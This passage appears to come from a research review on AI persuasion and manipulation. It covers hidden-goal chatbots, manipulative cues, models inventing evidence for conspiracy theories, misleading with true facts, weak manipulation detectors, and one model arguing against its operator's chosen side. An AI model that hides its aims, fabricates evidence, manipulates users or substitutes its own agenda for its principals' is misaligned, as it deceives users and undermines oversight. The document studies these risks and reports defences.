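Some models, notably Qwen3-32B, often neither refused nor tried to persuade. When told to argue for a crime, Qwen might describe how police catch people who commit it. A test that counted only refusals would not have distinguished these replies from real attempts at persuasion.

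*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion for fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful statements, but Gemini 3 Pro did so for almost all of them. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% when it reasoned briefly before replying and about 25% when it reasoned at length. The rate had also risen and fallen across earlier versions of Gemini Pro. A developer would therefore have to repeat the test for each version and each setting that users can choose.

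### How well the evaluator judges attempts

To check the evaluator, three researchers labelled a sample of messages. Attempts greatly outnumbered other replies, so they chose a more balanced sample. The evaluator matched their majority verdict 84% of the time overall, and 77% of the time on the clearly harmful topics, where errors matter most. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance, was 0.66 overall, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The sample left out outright refusals because they are easy to label, so the evaluator is probably more accurate than this across all replies.

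The results do not depend much on which model judges the conversations. When Kowal and colleagues gave the same conversations to five evaluators, GPT-4o's attempt rate on clearly harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65%. Changing the simulated listener to Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a range of 57% to 74%, partly because GPT-4o refused less often. The listener can affect the score even if it isn't persuaded, because the persuader replies to what it writes.

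The evaluator is much worse at judging how hard a model is trying. The researchers told GPT-4o to persuade at a set intensity and asked the evaluator to identify that intensity. It was right 86% of the time when choosing between two levels, 58% with three and 2% with a hundred. Exact matches are hard on a hundred-point scale, but the evaluator also chose some numbers, such as 85, far too often. The test can therefore compare how often models try to persuade, but not how forcefully they do it.

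### What is gained by leaving success out

A test that counts attempts to persuade doesn't require anyone to be persuaded, so a developer can test topics that would be off limits with people, and finish in about ten minutes. Counting attempts also reveals a danger that a test of success could miss, because a bad argument that fails on one listener may work on another, and an operator can send it to millions of people.

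The simulated listener also only has to be realistic enough to keep the conversation going. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) instead scores the persuader on how far the simulated listener changes its mind. The listener rates its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5, and the score is the increase in that rating divided by the largest increase possible. A move from 2 to 3 is one of three possible steps towards 5, so it scores 0.33. As in Cheng and You's test, the score depends heavily on which model plays the listener. GPT-4o resisted misinformation over 50% more strongly than Llama-3.3-70B did.

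The system prompt in the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation tells the model to persuade, so the evaluation mainly measures obedience. It does not show whether a model would begin persuading users on its own. It also does not separate manipulation from rational persuasion, since it counts an attempt whether the model gives sound evidence that the Earth orbits the Sun or invents the evidence. An attempt rate therefore differs from propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and testers have to look at how the model argues to measure that.

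### Nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues measured both propensity and efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour) in their nine studies, which tested Gemini 3 Pro. In the UK, the US and India alike, they ran one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health, and randomly assigned participants to three groups:

- **Explicit steering.** The system prompt gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative techniques.
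- **Non-explicit steering.** The system prompt gave the model the same kind of goal but did not mention manipulative techniques. It told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Information cards.** Participants read cards that favoured one side and did not talk to the model.

In the policy studies, participants discussed a national issue, such as whether the UK should invest in high-speed rail instead of local transport. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary £1,000, or its local equivalent, between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a real bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works fast but can leave people groggy and a slower one with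 few side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious. The researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window so that they would not discover that the campaign groups didn't exist. This also stopped participants from checking what the model told them.

The researchers measured belief change differently depending on where a person started. Someone who began on the side opposite the model's goal "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Someone who began neutral or on the model's side "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least halfway to the model's end of the scale, so a person who started at 60 would have to reach 80.

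Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In the policy studies, 232 people flipped after talking to the non-explicitly steered model and 276 did not, so the odds were 232 ÷ 276 = 0.84. Among people who read the cards, 174 flipped and 379 did not, so the odds were 174 ÷ 379 = 0.46. The odds ratio is 0.84 ÷ 0.46 = 1.83, where 1 would mean no difference.

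About one and a half times as many people flipped after the conversation with the model (46%) as after the cards (31%). The 1.83 is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities, so the table gives percentages, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
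| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
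| Paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The conversations changed behaviour less than belief. Compared with the cards, they significantly increased petition signing and the staking of bonuses, but not donations, requests for an adviser or any behaviour in the health studies. The petition result also adds less to the belief results than it seems to, because each petition matched the participant's final view. A model that persuaded more people would therefore collect more signatures even if it made nobody more willing to sign.

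### More manipulation, but often no more influence

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning another group ("othering")
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

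They did this only for the policy studies, because they had validated the judge only on that subject. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The rates are higher for whole conversations. If cues occurred independently, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one cue 84% of the time under explicit steering (1 − 0.697⁵) and 37% of the time under non-explicit steering. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures. A hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulation from a model instructed not to deceive.

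The exact rates are uncertain because the judge was unreliable on difficult cases. It was 95% accurate on clear examples but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set. On a small sample from that set, experts agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance, and they agreed with laypeople no more often than chance, so people evidently differ about what counts as a guilt trip. But the same judge scored both conditions, so its errors are unlikely to explain a threefold difference between them.

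Despite this difference in propensity, explicit steering was significantly more effective than non-explicit steering on only three of the twelve outcomes in the table: belief strengthening in finance and both belief measures in health. Perhaps the model's ordinary arguments did most of the persuading, as the experiments on information density would suggest, and manipulative cues added little.

However, the studies could have missed a moderate difference. In the policy studies, explicit steering flipped about 3.5 percentage points more people than non-explicit steering, but the margin of error was about six points, so the true difference could be anything from three points fewer to ten points more. Comparisons between releases have the same problem. Kowal and colleagues point out that the estimated odds of belief change roughly doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, but the margins of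 error were so wide that Google found no evidence that the newer model was more effective at manipulation. A company that compares such results with a safety threshold could pass a dangerous model because its study was too small.

Some cues were even associated with less influence. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model urged when it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned a group or cast doubt on institutions. Participants may have recognised the guilt trips and resisted them, as reactance theory predicts, or the model may have turned to guilt because they were already resisting. These are correlations, and the researchers tested many of them without adjusting for false positives. Randomly assigning models to use or avoid one cue at a time would show which explanation is right.

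### Differences between domains and countries

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health when measured by odds ratio, but the ratio also depends on how persuasive the cards were. Under explicit steering, 59% of the health participants who could strengthen their belief did so, compared with 49% in finance. The odds ratio was still lower in health (1.04) than in finance (4.76), because the health cards strengthened beliefs in 58% of readers and the finance cards in only 17%. The researchers presented the health cards as focus group reviews and the finance cards as analysts' views, and people may find reviews more convincing.

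Under non-explicit steering, participants also rated the model less helpful in health (2.7 out of 5) than in public policy (4.3), and they found it more repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions. If so, a safeguard meant to prevent bad medical advice may also have made the model less persuasive.

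Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed in five of 12. Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions and donate, but fewer strengthened their beliefs about policy. These comparisons pool all three groups, including people who only read the cards, so they show that the countries differed in how often people changed or acted, but not that the model's effect differed. The policies and funds also differed between India and the other two countries. To measure whether the model's effect varied, researchers would have to compare the model with the cards within each country and then compare the results across countries.

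### Advice from a chatbot with a hidden interest

The DeepMind researchers assigned the policy issues and set the choices in finance and health, but people often ask chatbots for advice about their own problems. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday use. Its 1,035 participants, from the US and the UK, chose from a list of questions that someone might really ask, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. They then talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns. They knew it was an AI but not that it might have a hidden aim.

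In two of the six experimental groups, the chatbot secretly served a harmful interest, such as selling risky investments or making the user depend on it. In another two, it had a hidden aim that was meant to benefit people, and in the last two it had no hidden aim. Chatbots with a hidden aim also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In each pair of groups, only one chatbot received a profile of the participant. Participants rated a belief related to the hidden aim before and after the conversation. For instance, people who asked about investing rated whether investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

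Participants whose chatbot served a harmful interest had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. If 40% of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds would raise the share to 57%. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, so the change may not have lasted. They also avoided serious risks such as self-harm, so the results may understate the effect a hidden interest could have on someone in a crisis.

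The researchers then tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could predict how far people's beliefs moved. They applied nine scores from earlier research to every conversation, including ratings of truthfulness and labels for manipulative tactics. Eight of the nine were almost uncorrelated with the size of the change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14.

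This agrees with the DeepMind finding that more cues often brought no more influence, but it does not show that manipulation is harmless or ineffective. The measure counted moves towards and away from the chatbot's goal alike, and it included small changes in rating that people would have made anyway. Both would hide some of the relationship between manipulation and influence. Still, a developer who filters out conversations that a detector flags can't assume that the rest have little effect on users.

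Model judges may also underrate how strongly a chatbot pursues a hidden aim. In a small sample of conversations, when the chatbot had a hidden aim, human annotators rated how strongly it pursued that aim at 4.5 out of 5 on average, while a model with similar instructions gave an average of 2.2. Both gave lower ratings when the chatbot had no hidden aim, so the model's ratings still distinguished the two cases.

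### Can a model stand in for a human listener?

The DeepMind researchers also tested Gemini 3 Pro on simulated participants, telling each one how much it knew about the subject and how strongly to resist. Manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Both rates were more than twice those with real people, but the ratio between them was similar, at about three to one.

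The simulated participants may have behaved in ways that invited more manipulation, as Akbulut and colleagues suspect. Another possible reason is that the researchers could prompt the model more aggressively, since no real person would read the replies. Such simulations help find instructions that make a model manipulative, but their rates poorly predict how often users will encounter manipulation.

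Predicting changes of belief is harder still. Shen and colleagues gave four models each participant's starting rating and the full conversation, and asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model's typical error was 20 points out of 100, while predicting the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. Adding the participant's personality and background made little difference. A simulated listener must also generate the person's side of the conversation, which these models were given.

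*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that none of the models tested could reproduce participants' initial views. The models' changes of belief differed significantly from people's unless the researchers supplied those views, and even then the match might not last through later rounds. This matters a great deal for a test that scores whether the listener was persuaded, but little for the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which assigns the listener an arbitrary starting belief and does not score its final belief.

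One alternative is to model the simulated listener's beliefs separately from its replies. The simulator in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) breaks each message into claims, updates the listener's beliefs by Bayesian rules, and only then writes a reply. Testers can see which claim changed the listener's beliefs, but not when a bored or suspicious user would leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated customers with real purchase outcomes, and its title describes this problem. A tester can program a simulated listener to quit after a set number of turns, but would need data from real users to choose the number.

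### From a test to a new setting

Suppose the developer of the tram campaign's chatbot wants evidence about its influence before the vote. The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation could show whether the model refuses to argue for harmful acts, but the campaign wants the chatbot to argue for the tram. A count of manipulative cues would be more useful because it could show whether the chatbot frightens residents or makes them feel guilty, though not how many of them change their minds.

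The DeepMind policy studies did measure that, and included a question about rail. But their participants had agreed to take part and were not free, as the resident is, to ignore the chatbot or look things up. The effect also varies greatly by subject. Under non-explicit steering, the odds ratio for flipping a belief was 3.05 in finance and 0.79 in health. Because results for the same model vary this much, none of them is a reliable forecast for a vote on a local tax.

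The developer could instead use simulated conversations to find the worst instructions and replies, then run a smaller experiment with local residents. If the chatbot raised the share who changed sides from 31% to 46%, as in the policy studies, an experiment with about 160 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, assuming everyone stayed in the conversation. If residents were free to leave and half of them closed the chatbot before it had any effect, the average rise would fall from 15 points to 7.5, and the experiment would need about 630 people in each group. Letting people leave makes the test more realistic, but the larger sample it requires may be one reason so few researchers do it.

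## Instructing a model to say only what is accurate

A developer who learns that a chatbot changes people's minds could tell it to say only what is accurate. This instruction needs only one sentence in the system prompt and still allows honest arguments. The levers study found that false claims did not make chatbots more persuasive, which is a reason to doubt that the instruction would achieve much. But that study was about political issues, which usually have true facts on both sides. A false conspiracy theory has fewer true facts in its favour, so the instruction should do more to hinder a chatbot that promotes one.

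### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

The design for testing this instruction comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

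*Science*, which published the study, issued a warning about it in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes inconsistent participant screening and a coding error that added stray rows to the public data. The researchers released corrected data that September as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two of their own experiments.

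Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether chatbots can increase belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. They could end the conversation after their second message, and on average sent four or five.

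The system prompt allowed the chatbot to invent evidence in the first, second and fourth experiments, but required accurate arguments in the third. The table shows the average change in belief.

| Experiment | Model | Chatbot argued for the theory | Chatbot argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
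| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which usually would not argue for the theories. None of the experiments had a control group that talked about something else. In a similar experiment with such a group, the group's belief fell by only 1.4 points, so most of these changes probably came from the conversations.

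When GPT-4o had permission to lie, it moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, one participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99%. In the first experiment, changes of at least 40 points were more common when the chatbot argued against people's theory (16% of people) than when it argued for it (7%).

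Participants got little warning from their impressions of the chatbot. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory, although ratings pooled across all four experiments were higher when it argued against one. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade. Frequent users may have learned to discount what chatbots tell them, but the experiments did not test this.

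### What the accuracy instruction changed

When the chatbot promoted a theory, the accuracy instruction cut the average rise in belief by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6. It made little difference when the chatbot argued against a theory. A model with web search checked the claims each chatbot made for its side. When GPT-4o promoted a theory, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. When it argued against one, only 4.5% of its claims were false to begin with, so there was little room for improvement, and the share fell to 4.0%.

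*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) helps explain why these rebuttals still worked under the rule. In the first of its two experiments, a chatbot reduced belief in a theory by 10.9 points when it argued in the usual way, but by only 3.8 points when it had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. Roughly halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference, though the experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than six points. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a conversation. If rebuttals work mainly by supplying relevant facts, they should remain effective under a rule that permits only accurate statements.

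The accuracy rule weakened the case for conspiracy theories because GPT-4o sometimes did not argue for them and made weaker arguments when it did. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was told to promote a theory, it did not try to. It often began with accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Since belief rose by 4.6 points on average overall, it must have risen by about 7.9 points in the other 85.2% (0.852 × 7.9 − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.6). Weaker arguments therefore account for about four points of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6, and non-compliance accounts for about three. These figures suggest that weaker arguments mattered at least as much as non-compliance, although Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to non-compliance.

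The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because the researchers recruited people for the second and third experiments separately. Those in the third were about 11 years younger on average. The effect of arguing against a theory was similar in both experiments, so differences between the samples are less likely to explain the result. The researchers also changed two instructions at once, removing the permission to invent evidence and adding the demand for accuracy. Removing the permission alone might have produced some of the improvement.

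A model can follow an instruction to be accurate only as far as it knows what is true. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports tests of seven chatbots in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, though nobody had told the chatbots to mislead. In one case, Claude told a Michigan voter that registration deadlines were later than they really were. An instruction to be accurate would not have supplied the right dates.

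The problem is worse just after a major event, when even investigators know little. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 people who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The chatbot had to challenge these theories before the facts were settled, so its approach included saying when there was too little information to reach a conclusion.

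### How true statements can mislead

Even with the accuracy rule, GPT-4o made people somewhat more likely to believe the theories. In each of the first three experiments, most of its claims in favour of them were accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot promoting the theory about chemical spraying could say that aircraft release chemicals to make rain, and that the US Army once sprayed particles over American cities to study how they spread. Both statements are true, but they mislead if the chatbot leaves out that the white trails behind airliners are mostly ice.

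The prosecutor in the Bayesian persuasion model could not lie either, and gained in the same way by choosing what to investigate. A fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will not notice a misleading selection of accurate claims, and the user may not either.

A rule to say only what is accurate would stop the tram chatbot from lying about the tax, but the chatbot could still give only the facts that favour the tram. In the DeepMind policy studies, Gemini 3 Pro changed many people's minds despite instructions not to deceive them, which suggests that a campaign would lose little persuasive power by following the rule.

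A stricter rule could require the chatbot to volunteer the strongest evidence against its own conclusion. This would address selection directly but be much harder to check. A fact-checker can look up whether a passenger forecast is correct, but would have to use judgement to decide whether an answer about the forecast should also have mentioned the cost to renters, and the two sides of the campaign would probably disagree about that.

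### Slant in ordinary summaries

A model can also select facts in a one-sided way when nobody has asked it to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The accounts came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o. Some of the GPT-4o accounts had a deliberately liberal or conservative slant. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. All the AI accounts were accurate.

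Participants then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Account | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 |

The default account moved opinion by 0.10 compared with Wikipedia, which would be 2.5 points on a 100-point scale and is about half the effect of the deliberately liberal version. An accuracy rule would not have prevented the default account's effect, since the summaries were already accurate.

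The evidence for this effect is fairly weak. The difference was statistically significant across all readers but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The experiment also shows only that the two sources differ, not which is more balanced, because Wikipedia is not a neutral standard. Further tests did find that GPT-4o tended to describe many similar events with a liberal slant.

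The way models learn may be one source of slant. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues that models reproduce majority accounts of history more often than minority ones because they predict text based on how often it occurs.

In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound if someone often asks chatbots for facts. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, a chatbot with a hidden aim had little cumulative effect, but it could argue only when one economic policy came up. A default slant could affect answers on many subjects, so people would encounter it more often. Readers in the history experiment could not ask follow-up questions. A user who asked how employers saw the strike might get a more balanced picture, but she would first have to notice that something was missing.

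### When the model refuses

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently from the other models in the fourth experiment. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried to in only 21.4% of conversations. It explicitly refused in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.0 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for it.

The other three models followed the instruction in 88% to 97% of conversations. False claims made up 40.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's case for the theories, 82.1% of Grok 4's and 88.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with 3.6% for GPT-5.2. Claude's share was the smallest of the three that complied, yet it raised belief at least as much as the others. The models differ in many other ways, but this is a further sign that persuasion does not depend on lying.

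A refusal would probably have left most people's beliefs roughly where they were, but GPT-5.2 argued the other side and changed them in a direction the operator had not chosen. Few people would object to this in the experiment, because a fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. On a disputed question such as the tram tax, however, a model that did this would replace the campaign's influence over the resident with its own.

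### Correcting false beliefs afterwards

The researchers had an ethical duty to undo the harm, and doing so also let them test corrections. They told people who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have used false information. They then gave a second chatbot the full conversation, including the hidden system prompt, and it rebutted each false claim.

In the first experiment, the correction reduced belief by 19.2 points and left it 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it reduced belief by 15.4 points and left it 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant whose confidence in the spraying theory had reached 99% ended at 10%.

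Few real users would get a correction like this. It came within minutes, everyone had to take part, and the chatbot giving it had access to the first chatbot's messages and instructions. An operator who instructs a chatbot to lie has no reason to offer a correction. The researchers also measured belief immediately after the correction, so these results do not show how long its effect lasts.

Warning people before they hear a false claim avoids having to find them afterwards. WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, describes an experiment with 4,293 registered US voters. Some read a short AI-written article about a false election rumour before reading a persuasive article that promoted it. They were 0.55 points less confident in the rumour, on a 10-point scale, than people who first read about an unrelated subject. The effect was smaller a week later. Someone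 also has to predict the rumour, which is easier for claims that return at every election, such as those about voting machines, than for evidence that a chatbot invents during a conversation.

### What people would share with others

People who come to believe something still decide whether to repeat it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it.

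When models argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. Arguing for a theory had much less effect on sharing. Willingness to share a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and all three increases could have been due to chance. Yet the same models had raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

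The difference between the two directions also appeared among people whose belief had not moved toward the chatbot's position. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious in public because sharing false claims can damage their reputation. If so, this caution is a form of audience agency that continues after the conversation ends, and it could slow the spread of a false belief even when the chatbot has persuaded someone.

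The posts were imaginary, and people might behave differently among friends who already accept a theory. Caution about sharing also protects other people more than the person who was persuaded. If the tram chatbot convinces the resident of something false, she can still vote based on that belief even if she never posts about it.

### Who controls the instruction

In these experiments, the order to be accurate and the permission to lie were both given in the system prompt, so whoever writes that prompt decides which one the model receives. An honest campaign could use an accuracy instruction to stop its chatbot from inventing things, but a dishonest one could leave the instruction out, and users would normally have no way to tell.

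A developer can make the restriction harder to remove by training the model to refuse regardless of the system prompt. But an operator can then switch to another model, and three of the four leading models in the fourth experiment would have complied. The operator can also choose an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run on their own computers and train further. The developer cannot monitor or recall those copies. People can circumvent safeguards in other models too. With GPT-4o, removing the safeguards made little difference, because the standard version already tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

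Safeguards may also depend on how people access the model. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the voting tests because the testers had used its developer interface for part of the work. The testers said they found similar results through the ordinary website.

The company that runs a social network may control both the model's instructions and where its answers appear. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* examines a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts. Its audit found a slant against abortion rights in explanations of posts about abortion and traced it to specific design choices. The company could change those choices, but readers would have trouble detecting the slant, because each explanation they see could be accurate.

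## Telling users what the chatbot is trying to do

A user who cannot see a chatbot's instructions could still take them into account if told what they are. Lawmakers have mostly required a simpler measure, identity disclosure, which tells users that they are talking to an AI. Intent disclosure also tells users what the operator has instructed the AI to persuade them of, and how.

### An AI label compared with the full instructions

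Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of notice on 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July, just before the EU's labelling rule took effect. Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with GPT-5.6 Terra, and then rated their support again. The chatbot always argued for the policy. It used the system prompt that had worked best in the levers study, with instructions to rely on facts and evidence and to hide its goal of persuading the user.

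The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw no notice. The second saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. They had to keep the card open for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The third group's card also stated that the chatbot's goal was to make them support the policy, quoted its instructions, and disclosed that they included an order to hide this goal. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to the notice.

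| | No notice | AI label | AI label, aim and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Chatbot's claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

The label made no visible difference, but the fuller notice halved the shift. Compared with the label alone, the notice reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

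Participants who read the instructions argued back more in their messages and reported doing so more in their heads. They also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative. They were not noticeably angrier, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group, so reactance is unlikely to explain the smaller shift in their attitudes. The notice seems to have made people read more critically, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. However, the researchers measured attitudes before asking about these reactions, so they cannot show that the criticism caused the smaller shift.

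Participants who saw the full notice also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more willing to see it penalised. This may be partly because the notice disclosed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal. An honest campaign would not give that order, so a notice might harm its reputation less but also protect its audience less. The experiment disclosed the aim, the method and the secrecy together, so it cannot separate their effects.

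### How to show that a label has no effect

An ordinary significance test cannot show that a label has no effect, because a study can miss a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test to check whether they could rule out every difference large enough to matter.

Before collecting data, the researchers set the smallest difference they would care about at 3.7 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. They then tested the claim that the label lowers persuasion by at least 3.7 points and the claim that it raises persuasion by at least that much. If they can reject both, they can conclude that the true effect lies in between. Each test allows a 5% chance of error, so this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits between −3.7 and 3.7. After adjustment for starting attitudes and differences between policies, the label's estimated effect was 0.06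 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well within those limits.

The choice of limit matters because a label that removed 3.7 of the 12.6 points would have cut persuasion by 29%, which many regulators would welcome. But the interval is narrower than the limit, so a reduction of more than about two points, or 16%, is unlikely.

The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. Even without it, 98% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label. People had not overlooked the label, since 97.8% of those shown it recalled it.

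Someone who takes the chatbot for a person, as almost all the participants did in the week-long fraud experiment described earlier, would learn from a label that it is an AI. But the label might not make them harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which dialogues were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. People may want to know for other reasons, such as deciding whether to confide in the chatbot.

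### A general warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that could be shown to users of any chatbot. It explains that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they may present only one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. It does not tell users what the chatbot they are using will argue.

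The two experiments involved 3,208 Americans in total. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Their final score combined four opinion questions with a choice between two charities, one that campaigns against gentrification and one that favours zoning reform. The warning reduced this score by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change in attitude by 3.2 points, a result just short of statistical significance. A third group read the same warning plus a sentence naming the side the AI was instructed to argue for, which reduced the change by 3.5 points.

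Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48.1% across the combined experiments (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). This is a reduction of only about two points, because some of the conversations persuaded people little even without a warning. Participants' trust in generative AI fell slightly more with a warning than without one, but the difference was 0.8 points out of 100 and could easily be due to chance.

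Neither this study nor Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's had a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, so the measured shifts include any change that would have happened anyway. This matters more for Orchinik and Rand because their chatbot usually argued against the participant's first answer. People who give an extreme answer at first tend to give a milder one later, and a warning cannot prevent that. If this tendency caused some of the measured change, the warnings removed more than half of the real persuasion.

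### Why a vague warning worked and a clear label did not

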